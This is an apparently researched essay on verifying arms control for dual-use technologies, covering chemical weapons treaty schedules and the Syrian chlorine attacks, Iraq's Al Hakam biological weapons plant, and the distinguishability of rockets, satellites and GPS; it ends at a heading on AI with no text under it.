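Researchers once studied epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog, as a painkiller. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with it. The treaty's lists don't mention epibatidine, but in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the director-general said that any toxic chemical used to kill someone through its toxicity is a chemical weapon.

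The same rule can make a product legal or illegal, depending on the setting. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed CS in several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine.

### The three schedules

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit but don't define what is illegal. The guidelines in the treaty text published by the OPCW sort chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much industry needs them.

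Schedule 1 contains substances with little or no civilian use, including sarin and mustard gas. A country may hold them only for research, medicine or protection, and no more than one tonne in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those, such as phosgene, that industry may make in large quantities.

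Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, although Vaynman and Volpe give it as an example of a Schedule 3 chemical. A further category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, but this excludes chlorine, which contains no carbon.

| Chemical | Civilian use | Role in a weapon | Schedule | A site must declare above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
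| Thiodiglycol | Solvent in inks | Precursor of mustard gas | 2 | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year |
| Phosgene | Making plastics | The weapon itself | 3 | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Chlorine | Water treatment | The weapon itself | None | No requirement | None |

Of these three chemicals, phosgene is the closest to a weapon but has the loosest rules. It can kill without further processing, yet a site can make 30 times as much of it as of thiodiglycol before having to declare anything. Lower thresholds would subject many more plants to the rules, and the treaty requires its members to avoid hampering their chemical industries.

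Trade rules follow the same order. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They may sell those countries Schedule 3 chemicals if the buyer's government certifies the end use and promises not to pass the chemicals on. According to Vaynman and Volpe, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

### How tonnage decides what a plant reports

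An ink factory that blends six tonnes of thiodiglycol a year into its products is above the one-tonne declaration threshold, because blending counts as processing. Through its government, it must declare its location, its main activities, the amount of thiodiglycol it handled and the purpose. The OPCW cannot send routine inspectors, because the factory is below the ten-tonne inspection threshold. Declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds (UK government, 2025).

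Suppose a large order raises the factory's plans for 2027 to 12 tonnes. The government has to declare this at least 60 days before the year begins, and the site then becomes open to inspection. If the order arrives later, the deadline is five days before the extra work starts. Even if the factory returns to six tonnes in 2028, inspectors may visit until the end of 2030, because the rule also counts production in the previous three calendar years.

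If the factory made 12 tonnes of phosgene instead, it would not have to declare it. If it only bought phosgene, it would not have to declare any amount, because the Schedule 3 rules for plants apply only to production.

A government could try to evade the thresholds by spreading thiodiglycol among several sites, each handling less than a tonne. However, it also has to report national totals, including imports and exports for each trading partner. If another country reports selling it 20 tonnes and the government reports buying only five, the OPCW can ask about the discrepancy. This check depends on the seller reporting honestly, and it doesn't help when a country makes the chemical itself.

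### Inspections that protect trade secrets

Negotiations on the Convention began in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. As Vaynman and Volpe recount, the negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of civilian plants without exposing commercial secrets or unrelated military work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses managed access, which lets inspectors enter a site, though its operators may lock up data and cover sensitive equipment. Chemical companies helped design the procedures, and in many countries they were already used to government safety and pollution inspections. Because few military units handled chemical weapons, inspections could also avoid exposing most other military secrets.

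Inspections are stricter for Schedule 2 chemicals than for Schedule 3. At the ink factory, the OPCW would give at least 48 hours' notice and could stay for up to 96 hours. Its inspectors could examine storage areas, pipes, waste and the outside of reaction vessels, and test samples for undeclared chemicals. They could also check the records for signs of diversion. If the factory had received 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol but could account for only nine, it would have to explain the difference. At a phosgene plant, the OPCW gives 120 hours' notice, normally stays no more than 24 hours, and sees the records only if the country agrees.

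The treaty also limits routine inspections. No site in these categories receives more than two a year. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals combined, the annual limit for each country is three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight inspections a year.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries. Only ten were at Schedule 3 sites, while 130 were at plants making unlisted organic chemicals. These plants matter because their equipment is so versatile (UK government, 2016). The director-general warned in March 2026 that rising costs and worsening security might prevent the OPCW from completing the 210 inspections planned for that year.

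Routine inspections check what a country has declared, so they are unlikely to find a secret plant. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### What happened to the stockpiles

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons. That completed the destruction of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. It was a major achievement but not a demanding test of the general purpose criterion, because most of the material was mustard gas and nerve agents, which have little or no peaceful use.

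Chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China remain a separate problem. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items, according to the OPCW. The OPCW's director-general said the era of destruction would not end until the rest were destroyed.

Some chemical weapons factories were converted to civilian work instead of being destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors unimpeded access to a converted plant for ten years, after which the OPCW's Executive Council decides what checks should continue. Inspectors recently visited two such plants, one in Russia and one in Iraq.

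### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It had to destroy its declared stockpile, but it could keep chlorine for civilian purposes like any other country.

In 2018 the treaty's members told the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since found "reasonable grounds" to hold the Syrian air force responsible for four chlorine attacks. In March 2017 a helicopter dropped a cylinder through the roof of a hospital in Ltamenah, affecting at least 30 people, according to the report quoted by Al-Bab (2020). *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon* (Global Issues, 2021) reports that another cylinder affected at least 12 people in Saraqib in February 2018. The deadliest of the four attacks was in Douma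 in April 2018, where chlorine from two cylinders killed 43 people, according to *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use* (Rozei, 2023).

The latest finding concerns Kafr Zeita, where a cylinder hit a cave system on 1 October 2016 and injured 35 people. The OPCW (2022) established that someone had used an industrial chlorine cylinder as a weapon, but it did not attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

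The gas and the cylinder are both ordinary industrial goods, so finding them at a site is not enough to show who used them. The investigators also had to establish which unit's helicopter had dropped the cylinder, and when. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) added a note to its list of cylinder markings to explain that such containers have many uses.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would probably not have prevented these attacks. One or two cylinders hold far less than the 30-tonne declaration threshold, and the rules would not have covered users who bought the gas. A threshold low enough to cover a few cylinders would also cover waterworks all over the world. Nobody could account for chlorine as closely as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium, which only a few plants separate.

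The quantity test is therefore useful against a government building up a large stock, but not against one that takes a few cylinders from civilian supply. In the second case, enforcement has to rely on evidence collected after people have been hurt. The general purpose criterion still makes the attack a clear violation, even though the chlorine was legal to own. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights under the treaty, but Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

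### Weapons that Syria never declared

Assad's government had also hidden purpose-made chemical weapons, a failure of the declaration system unrelated to dual use. In March 2026, 19 of the 26 gaps that the OPCW had identified in Syria's declarations were still unresolved, and more than 100 locations needed checking. That January, inspectors had gone to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that the cylinders had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard a month earlier.

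Syria's new government has given inspectors much better access. In May 2026 they found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). Russia's delegate to the UN Security Council questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. On 9 July the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, as Eyon reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026).

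In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

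The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify attackers only in Syria. In Ukraine, it can confirm that a sample contains CS, but its members would need to make a new decision before it could identify who used the CS. The OPCW has also received allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but its director-general said it had no authority to act there on its own initiative.

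## Al Hakam, an Iraqi plant that made biological weapons

In biology, a whole factory can serve civilian or military purposes. Vaccine makers, brewers and weapons programmes all grow microbes in fermenters, which are closed vessels of nutrient liquid kept under controlled conditions. Al Hakam, in the desert about 60 km south-west of Baghdad, was Iraq's main plant for making biological weapons agents. UN inspectors first visited it almost four years before Iraq admitted its purpose.

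### A secret plant with second-hand equipment

In 1985 Iraq set up a small biological weapons group at its chemical weapons complex near Samarra. Foreign companies had largely designed and built that complex, so outsiders learned its purpose, and exporting countries tightened their trade rules. Iraq avoided this mistake at Al Hakam, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body for Iraq from 1999. Iraq built the plant between March and December 1988 without foreign contractors, and ordered equipment in the names of other Iraqi organisations.

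Iraq tried to buy large fermenters abroad in 1988, but the suppliers could not get export licences. Iraq then took smaller ones from a veterinary laboratory and an existing plant for animal feed protein. Export controls could not prevent this because the equipment was already in the country.

In 1989, Al Hakam began making botulinum toxin, a poison that paralyses muscles. It also produced the bacterium that causes anthrax. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq stepped up production and filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It deployed these weapons in January 1991 but never used them.

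During the Gulf War, the coalition bombed a baby milk factory and a veterinary company that it suspected of biological weapons work. It did not bomb Al Hakam because nobody outside Iraq had identified it as a weapons plant.

### The animal feed story

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples, copy documents and interview staff. Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons programme and listed Al Hakam as a civilian site. It later maintained that the plant had always been meant only to produce single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes.

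Before the first biological weapons inspectors arrived, Iraq cleaned the sites it had used, removed documents and rearranged equipment. A team reached Al Hakam in September 1991, and the samples it took tested negative for biological warfare agents.

Inspectors could not settle the question from the equipment either, because a feed plant also needs fermenters. According to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), all biological production equipment is inherently dual use and has no features that point unambiguously to weapons. Some missile parts and chemical precursors, by contrast, have no use except in weapons. UNSCOM eventually monitored about 80 biological sites in Iraq, and it had to consider places such as hospitals, universities, breweries and distilleries.

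The inspectors also misread the plant's safety standards. Judging by the standards they knew from home, they expected a factory for lethal bacteria to have strong barriers against leaks, but Al Hakam's were weak. In 1994 one team's internal report concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. The report is said to have infuriated some of the team's members. Iraq later explained that it had accepted a moderate risk of contamination.

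### Seventeen missing tonnes

According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the Iraq War, UNSCOM changed its approach in autumn 1994. It tried to draw up a material balance, comparing the equipment and growth medium (the nutrient mixture in which microbes multiply) that Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for.

In April 1995 United Nations inspectors reported that an Iraqi state purchasing body had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. About 22 tonnes were still in storage, and some 17 tonnes were missing.

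Iraq said the medium was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. But by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years. It also came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, whereas hospital laboratories normally receive packs of a kilogram or less because the medium spoils soon after opening.

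Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, although the inspectors had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. It said the missing 17 tonnes had gone to hospitals in regions where rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the war. No hospital in a region without riots had received any. Iraq produced some delivery documents but then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

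The site had raised suspicions from the start. Air-defence units surrounded it, and its bunker-style buildings stood far apart. Iraq said it was meant to be one of the world's largest plants of its kind, but could not produce any public announcement about it. Iraq had also falsified a fermenter's certificate to say that the machine would go to another site. The animal house had an elaborate air filtration system, which was unnecessary for feeding trials but would suit experiments with infectious agents.

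Each of these features could have had an innocent explanation. Iraq said, for example, that the filters were meant to stop animal diseases from spreading. The growth medium was stronger evidence because Iraq had to account for a specific quantity, and inspectors could check every explanation it gave against hospital records, packaging and suppliers.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Iraq was under pressure both from the evidence and because it wanted the Security Council to lift economic sanctions. Its deputy prime minister had called biology the one significant issue left, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995).

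Iraq made its admission about Al Hakam five weeks before Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, left Baghdad on 7 August. His defection, which is sometimes credited with the breakthrough, instead brought out much of the rest. On 17 August Iraq acknowledged the filled bombs and warheads and additional production sites, and three days later inspectors obtained a large cache of documents at a chicken farm. According to UNMOVIC, none of the intelligence tips from foreign governments had named Al Hakam.

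### Demolition in 1996

Iraqi workers destroyed the plant under UN supervision in May and June 1996. The United Nations (1996) announced that the workers had blown up every building and set several hundred pieces of damaged equipment in concrete. They left the roads intact so that inspectors could keep checking the site. Samples from the site's waste dumps that year contained raised levels of anthrax spores, physical evidence that the first inspection had not found.

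The demolition also involved decisions about dual use. The inspectors spared some furniture, air conditioners and chillers. Iraq had asked to keep three industrial chillers for hospitals, but then moved one to a factory without the required notice and said it would be used on the production lines. The inspectors had to install a camera to monitor the chiller (UNSCOM, 1996).

### Why microbes are hard to account for

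The missing growth medium showed that Iraq's story was false, but not how much anthrax or toxin Iraq had made. A centrifuge plant cannot create uranium-235, so inspectors can compare the amount that goes in with the amount that comes out. Microbes multiply, so they cannot be tracked this way. UNMOVIC noted that a single vial of seed stock, the starting culture, is enough to produce large amounts of agent.

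Iraq said it had imported 103 vials of bacteria and used 13 of them. It gave the other 90 to the inspectors unopened. The vials were easy to count, but UNMOVIC considered it virtually impossible to trace everything grown from the opened ones. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, a fixed amount below which a loss matters less.

The amount of growth medium gives only a rough upper limit on production, because much of it can spoil, go to waste or remain unused. According to UNSCOM, estimates based on medium or on equipment capacity were far above the amounts Iraq declared. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991, but it had no records to prove this. According to the United Nations (1999), the inspectors could not present a material balance for biology because neither side of the calculation had a firm basis.

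This uncertainty helped make the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In February, weeks before the invasion, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but could have made 25,000. A similar gap in Iraq's accounts had led inspectors to a real weapons programme in 1995. This time, UNMOVIC later found no evidence that Iraq had restarted the programme, and concluded that it appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991.

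### How quickly a vaccine plant can change sides

Iraq built Al Hakam for weapons from the beginning, so the plant is a better example of disguise than of conversion. Al Dawrah, a factory in Baghdad that a foreign company had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine, is a better example of conversion. Iraq took it over for weapons work after invading Kuwait in August 1990, and by November it was producing botulinum toxin. An agricultural research centre at Al Fudaliyah needed no significant changes to its infrastructure for weapons work.

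The switch at Al Dawrah took about three months. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran's centrifuges could have turned low-enriched uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about half that time.

The larger difference is that inspectors can detect diverted uranium more easily than a change in what a vaccine plant makes. A government that diverts uranium has to remove measured material from its accounts, and the IAEA aims to check the most sensitive stocks every month. A vaccine plant can switch to another product and back without any comparable stock going missing. Inspectors who visited Al Dawrah between 1991 and 1995 recognised that it could make biological agents, but concluded that it was legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. They did not learn that this conclusion was wrong until Iraq told them.

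Filling bombs and warheads has no civilian counterpart, so it should have been easier to recognise. But Iraq had adapted its biological bombs from its chemical programme. When inspectors saw some of these bombs empty in 1991, they accepted Iraq's statement that the bombs were chemical weapons.

### Why the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Like the later chemical treaty, it relies on a general purpose criterion, so members may keep microbes and toxins for peaceful or protective work. But it created no counterpart to the OPCW. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

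The technical explanation is that inspections would not work well enough to be worth having. Fermenters are common, small samples can grow into large stocks, and a plant can remove most traces of what it has made. The negotiators also thought less was at stake than in a nuclear treaty. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its planners saw little military use for them.

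That was a serious misjudgement, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not detect violations and would put commercial secrets and national security at risk. That December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

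The first of these American objections was technical and the other two were political. Drug companies feared that inspectors could learn valuable production methods or take away a proprietary microbe in a sample. Governments had similar worries about biodefence, the research that armies and health agencies do to protect people against biological attack. Inspectors in a biodefence laboratory might discover which threats a country could not yet counter. They might also ask whether the work was really defensive. That was a reasonable question about Project Clear Vision, in which American researchers had recreated Soviet bomblets.

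Supporters of the protocol did not expect it to detect every violation. They argued that visits would make cheating riskier, and that chemical inspectors already protected trade secrets through managed access. Al Hakam offers evidence for both sides. UNSCOM had far stronger powers than the protocol would have granted, because the Security Council had imposed them on a defeated country, yet it still needed almost four years to uncover the programme. But it did succeed, and the figure that did most to discredit Iraq's story, hospital use of less than 200 kg a year, came from Iraq's own declarations. Compulsory declarations give inspectors claims to check, even if the inspectors cannot count microbes.

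Because of the technical problem, no treaty could offer the kind of assurance that nuclear accounting provides. Commercial secrecy and biodefence do more to explain why the biological weapons treaty has no inspections at all, since the chemical treaty has inspectors despite some of the same technical difficulties.

In 2006 the members created a support unit in Geneva, but it has only a handful of staff and no power to inspect. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many do not, and nobody verifies the reports that are submitted. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use the complaint procedure, accusing the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation, with only China joining Russia in favour.

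Prior (2026) noted in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty banning biological weapons still had no independent inspection body. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban, using an AI verification system. A working group that members set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty was meeting in Geneva in December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the group to act quickly, warning that AI could dramatically increase the threat.

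## Rockets and satellites

The overlap between civilian and military technology can change over time. In the early 1960s the same models of rocket often launched both satellites and nuclear warheads, but within about a decade space launchers and missiles were easy to tell apart. The overlap grew for satellites. Most early satellites had a single recognisable job, but by the 1980s a civilian spacecraft could do some of the things a weapon could.

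### One rocket for two jobs

To put a satellite into low orbit, a rocket lifts it above the atmosphere and accelerates it sideways to almost 8 km per second. An intercontinental ballistic missile needs to reach about 7 km per second. Its warhead needs a heat shield to survive re-entry and precise guidance to hit a target, but the missile's engines, tanks and lower stages can be identical to those of a satellite launcher.

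In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a modified R-7 missile, which had made its first successful long-range flight that August. The first American astronauts to orbit the Earth rode on modified Atlas missiles. Both countries also tested missiles at the sites where they launched satellites, Baikonur in the Soviet Union and Cape Canaveral in the United States. Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1962 US intelligence estimate, according to which the Soviet space and missile programmes "used the same boosters and launching facilities".

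### The missile freeze of 1964

On 21 January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of nuclear missiles, bombers and missile defences. The proposal did not limit space launchers, so either country could have cheated by building extra rockets, calling them space launchers and storing them until it wanted more missiles.

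The American plan was meant to close this gap with inspections. Each side would declare every factory that made missiles or space boosters, and say in advance how many boosters it planned to build and what each was for. It would also announce every launch and let inspectors look at the rocket beforehand.

The Soviet Union refused inspections. It also had another reason to reject the freeze, since it was behind in missiles and expected to catch up soon. American officials privately worried that inspectors who examined re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads, could learn how American missiles would get past Soviet defences. They decided that opening these factories would not be in the national interest. The freeze might have failed even if space launchers had looked nothing like missiles, but the similarity meant the agreement needed far more inspection than either government wanted.

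### How missiles and launchers grew apart

Military needs drove the separation of missiles from space launchers. A missile meant to deter an attack must be able to survive an attack, and its crew must be able to launch it at short notice in bad weather. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore moved their missiles from open launch pads into hardened underground silos, often in remote areas, and later put some on special trucks. The United States switched mainly to solid fuel, which can stay in a rocket for years. Most Soviet missiles still used liquid fuel, but of a type that crews could store on board.

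Space agencies were in less of a hurry. They built larger rockets to lift heavier loads and kept launching them from well-known sites with towers and fuel lines. Crews usually fueled the rockets on the pad after days of preparation, and often waited for good weather.

By 1971 American intelligence analysts could easily tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space launchers. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the two countries froze the number of their missile launchers, which on land mostly meant silos. Each used its own satellites to check on the other, and the United States no longer asked for on-site inspections.

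There are other explanations for this success. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, and spy satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the analysts who wrote the 1971 estimate pointed to differences in the rockets and launch sites, not to better cameras. This is good evidence that the rockets mattered, but it doesn't rule out that better satellites mattered too, since a silo's remote location only helps an observer who can photograph it.

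Space launchers and missiles could become similar again. The United States and the Soviet Union generally converted missiles into space launchers, which caused little concern. The United States retired its last launcher derived from the Thor missile in 2018. India instead used solid-fuel motors from its space programme to develop long-range missiles. Iran launched a satellite from a mobile launcher in 2020 and tested a solid-fuel satellite rocket in 2022, although mobile launchers and solid fuel are more typical of missiles. Turning a space launcher into a weapon would still take considerable work, and outside observers have so far been able to tell space launches from missile launches.

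### Satellites become harder to identify

The first Soviet spy satellite, Zenit, used the same basic capsule as the spacecraft that carried the first cosmonauts. But its cameras needed much steadier pointing, so engineers had to redesign the craft. In 1969 an American intelligence analyst showed that anyone who knew what to look for could usually work out a Soviet satellite's type from public information about its orbit and radio signals.

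The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but does not provide for inspections. American officials were confident that they could detect any large deployment. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, because missiles on the ground could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively. The treaty therefore did little to test whether observers could tell satellites apart.

In the 1970s spacecraft became much better at approaching and docking with one another. A craft that can get close enough to a satellite to repair it can also damage it. Some Soviet analysts feared that the American Space Shuttle might attack satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In 1982 the CIA expected that a planned Soviet space station would give the armed forces civilian cover for research on anti-satellite and anti-submarine warfare.

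Armed forces and civilians also both adopted satellites, using them for communication, navigation, weather forecasts and images of the ground. Dual use remains a problem today. A British-led mission called RemoveDEBRIS tested a net for catching space junk in September 2018 and a harpoon in February 2019, and similar equipment could disable a working satellite.

### Three failed attempts to limit anti-satellite weapons

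An anti-satellite weapon can be a missile launched from the ground or an aircraft, or a spacecraft that approaches its target in orbit. Both superpowers used satellites to watch for a nuclear attack, so both had something to gain from limiting such weapons.

In 1978 President Jimmy Carter's administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which was still under development. The Americans refused because they considered it civilian, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check that. They also suspected that some Soviet satellites carried hidden weapons. The talks ended in 1979 without an agreement.

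The second attempt, in the early 1980s, never reached real negotiations because the United States rejected the new limits the Soviet Union proposed, including draft treaties at the United Nations. A third round, from 1987 to 1989, also failed. American officials said a ban would need on-site inspections, but they did not want Soviet inspectors examining American spacecraft.

President Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that letting Soviet inspectors into American spacecraft might help, but could expose military secrets and harm civilian uses of space. The administration also had its own reasons to oppose a ban. It was developing an anti-satellite missile, which destroyed a satellite in a 1985 test, and it wanted space-based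 missile defences that a ban might have restricted.

Some scholars blame the failures on worsening relations, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But the first talks had stalled before then, and in June 1979 the same two governments signed SALT II, another missile agreement. In 1987 they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles under elaborate inspections, yet the space talks of those years produced nothing. The political relationship was the same for the missile and space talks in each period, so these comparisons are some of the best evidence that the technology itself affected the outcome.

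### GPS, one system with separate signals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an end product that serves soldiers and civilians at the same time, because each satellite broadcasts signals for both groups. The US Department of Defense launched the first prototype satellite in 1978, and the American military still runs the system.

Every satellite transmits the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts the delay into a distance. Because the receiver's clock is imperfect, the result for each satellite is

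measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 300 metres, because a radio signal travels that far in that time.

Until May 2000, the United States gave civilian GPS users less accurate positions than military users by deliberately adding small errors to the civilian signal, a practice known as selective availability. Civilian receivers were accurate to within about 100 metres most of the time. American and allied forces had receivers with secret keys, which let them remove the errors and use a more precise encrypted signal. When President Bill Clinton ended selective availability, civilian accuracy improved overnight to roughly 10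 to 20 metres.

By then the restriction was not achieving much. A receiver at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard provided this service to ships, countering a restriction imposed by another part of the government. During the 1991 Gulf War the army had too few military receivers and gave soldiers civilian ones, so the operator turned the errors off. The government also said in 2000 that it could now deny the civilian signal in one region without affecting the rest of the world.

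The encrypted signals are still in use and are harder to jam or imitate than the civilian one. But they don't stop an enemy from using the civilian signal, which is now accurate enough for many weapons. Tiered access to AI models also separates users of a shared end product, but a model's developer can refuse individual customers, whereas a satellite broadcasts to everyone below it.

Governments have also put limits on satellite navigation receivers. American export rules long treated a receiver as military equipment if it could work at altitudes above about 18 km and speeds above about 1,850 km per hour. Manufacturers therefore programmed civilian receivers to stop working under those conditions. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which exporting countries have coordinated their controls on missile technology since 1987, now uses a speed of 600 metres per second for airborne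 receivers. An airliner flies at less than half that speed, while a long-range missile far exceeds it. The limit doesn't restrict receivers for small attack drones, which are slower than airliners. Nor does it greatly hinder a government that can build its own receivers, since the format of the civilian signal is public.

### Twenty-four technologies compared

Rockets and satellites are two of the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examined in their 2023 study of arms control. They tried to include everything that countries have used as a weapon or weapon platform in modern times, from firearms and railway guns to drones. They divided the history of some technologies into periods because the technology had changed so much, which gave 29 episodes in total. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated the technology's distinguishability and integration as high or low, and examined whether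 governments had reached agreements and what had stood in the way.

Their theory is that low distinguishability makes closer monitoring necessary, while high integration makes that monitoring riskier. They expected agreements to be hardest to reach when both problems occur together, a combination they call the "dead zone".

| Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted outcome | Episodes | What happened |
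|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on early satellites |
| Low | Low | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
| High | High | Agreement possible with limited inspections | 16 | Many agreements, including on warships, aircraft and artillery |
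| Low | High | Dead zone | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later satellites, and a biological weapons treaty without inspectors |

In the largest group, governments often did not use inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships by tonnage, and governments relied on intelligence services to watch the shipyards. Where governments wanted inspections, they restricted them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could look at tanks and aircraft. Inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended after a fixed period, partly because both sides feared that the visits would reveal other weapons.

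Nuclear technology shows why both measures, distinguishability and integration, are needed. In 1967 an American official observed that intelligence could often locate a nuclear plant but usually could not tell what went on inside. If only distinguishability mattered, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should have faced the same trouble as a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Yet governments accepted IAEA safeguards, which the study attributes to low integration, because nuclear inspections reveal little about anything else.

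Vaynman and Volpe support this with records of talks between the United States and West Germany. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any risk to the rest of their armed forces. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which could show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. These records fit the theory well, but they don't show that low integration was decisive, because the superpowers also pressed other countries hard to join the treaty.

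### Problems with the evidence

The researchers coded the cases themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended. They published their coding rules and case studies, so others can check the ratings. But the rules leave a lot to judgement when the signs of distinguishability conflict.

Vaynman and Volpe say that specialised military units handle both chemical and biological weapons, and that both have civilian counterparts used throughout the economy. But they rate chemical technology as having low integration, because of its narrow military role, and put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone. If they had rated chemistry by its civilian uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors would have been a major exception to their theory. Politics also complicates the biological case. According to War on the Rocks, the failed talks on biological inspections included disputes over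 export controls as well as trade secrets and biodefence.

The study also assumes equal political conditions to isolate the effect of technology. This is reasonable, but it can't show how important technology is compared with rivalry between governments or a lack of interest in a deal. The group with the best prospects contains only two episodes, both mainly involving the United States and the Soviet Union.

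The larger difficulty for AI is that the paper excluded components such as microprocessors, technologies that only improve other weapons, support functions such as code-making and code-breaking, and the means of production. In a quick rating of 12 excluded examples, it found that ten would fall in the dead zone, including semiconductors, high-performance computers and GPS. The paper argued that adding them would have made the theory look better than it deserved, because governments had never seriously considered limiting these technologies and had little to gain from doing so.

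That was a careful choice, but the claim about governments is too strong. The study counts multilateral export controls as a form of arms control, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists include powerful computers and chipmaking equipment. Although these controls restrict sales to outsiders and not what members may own, they are still international limits on technologies that supposedly had none.

### The forecast for AI

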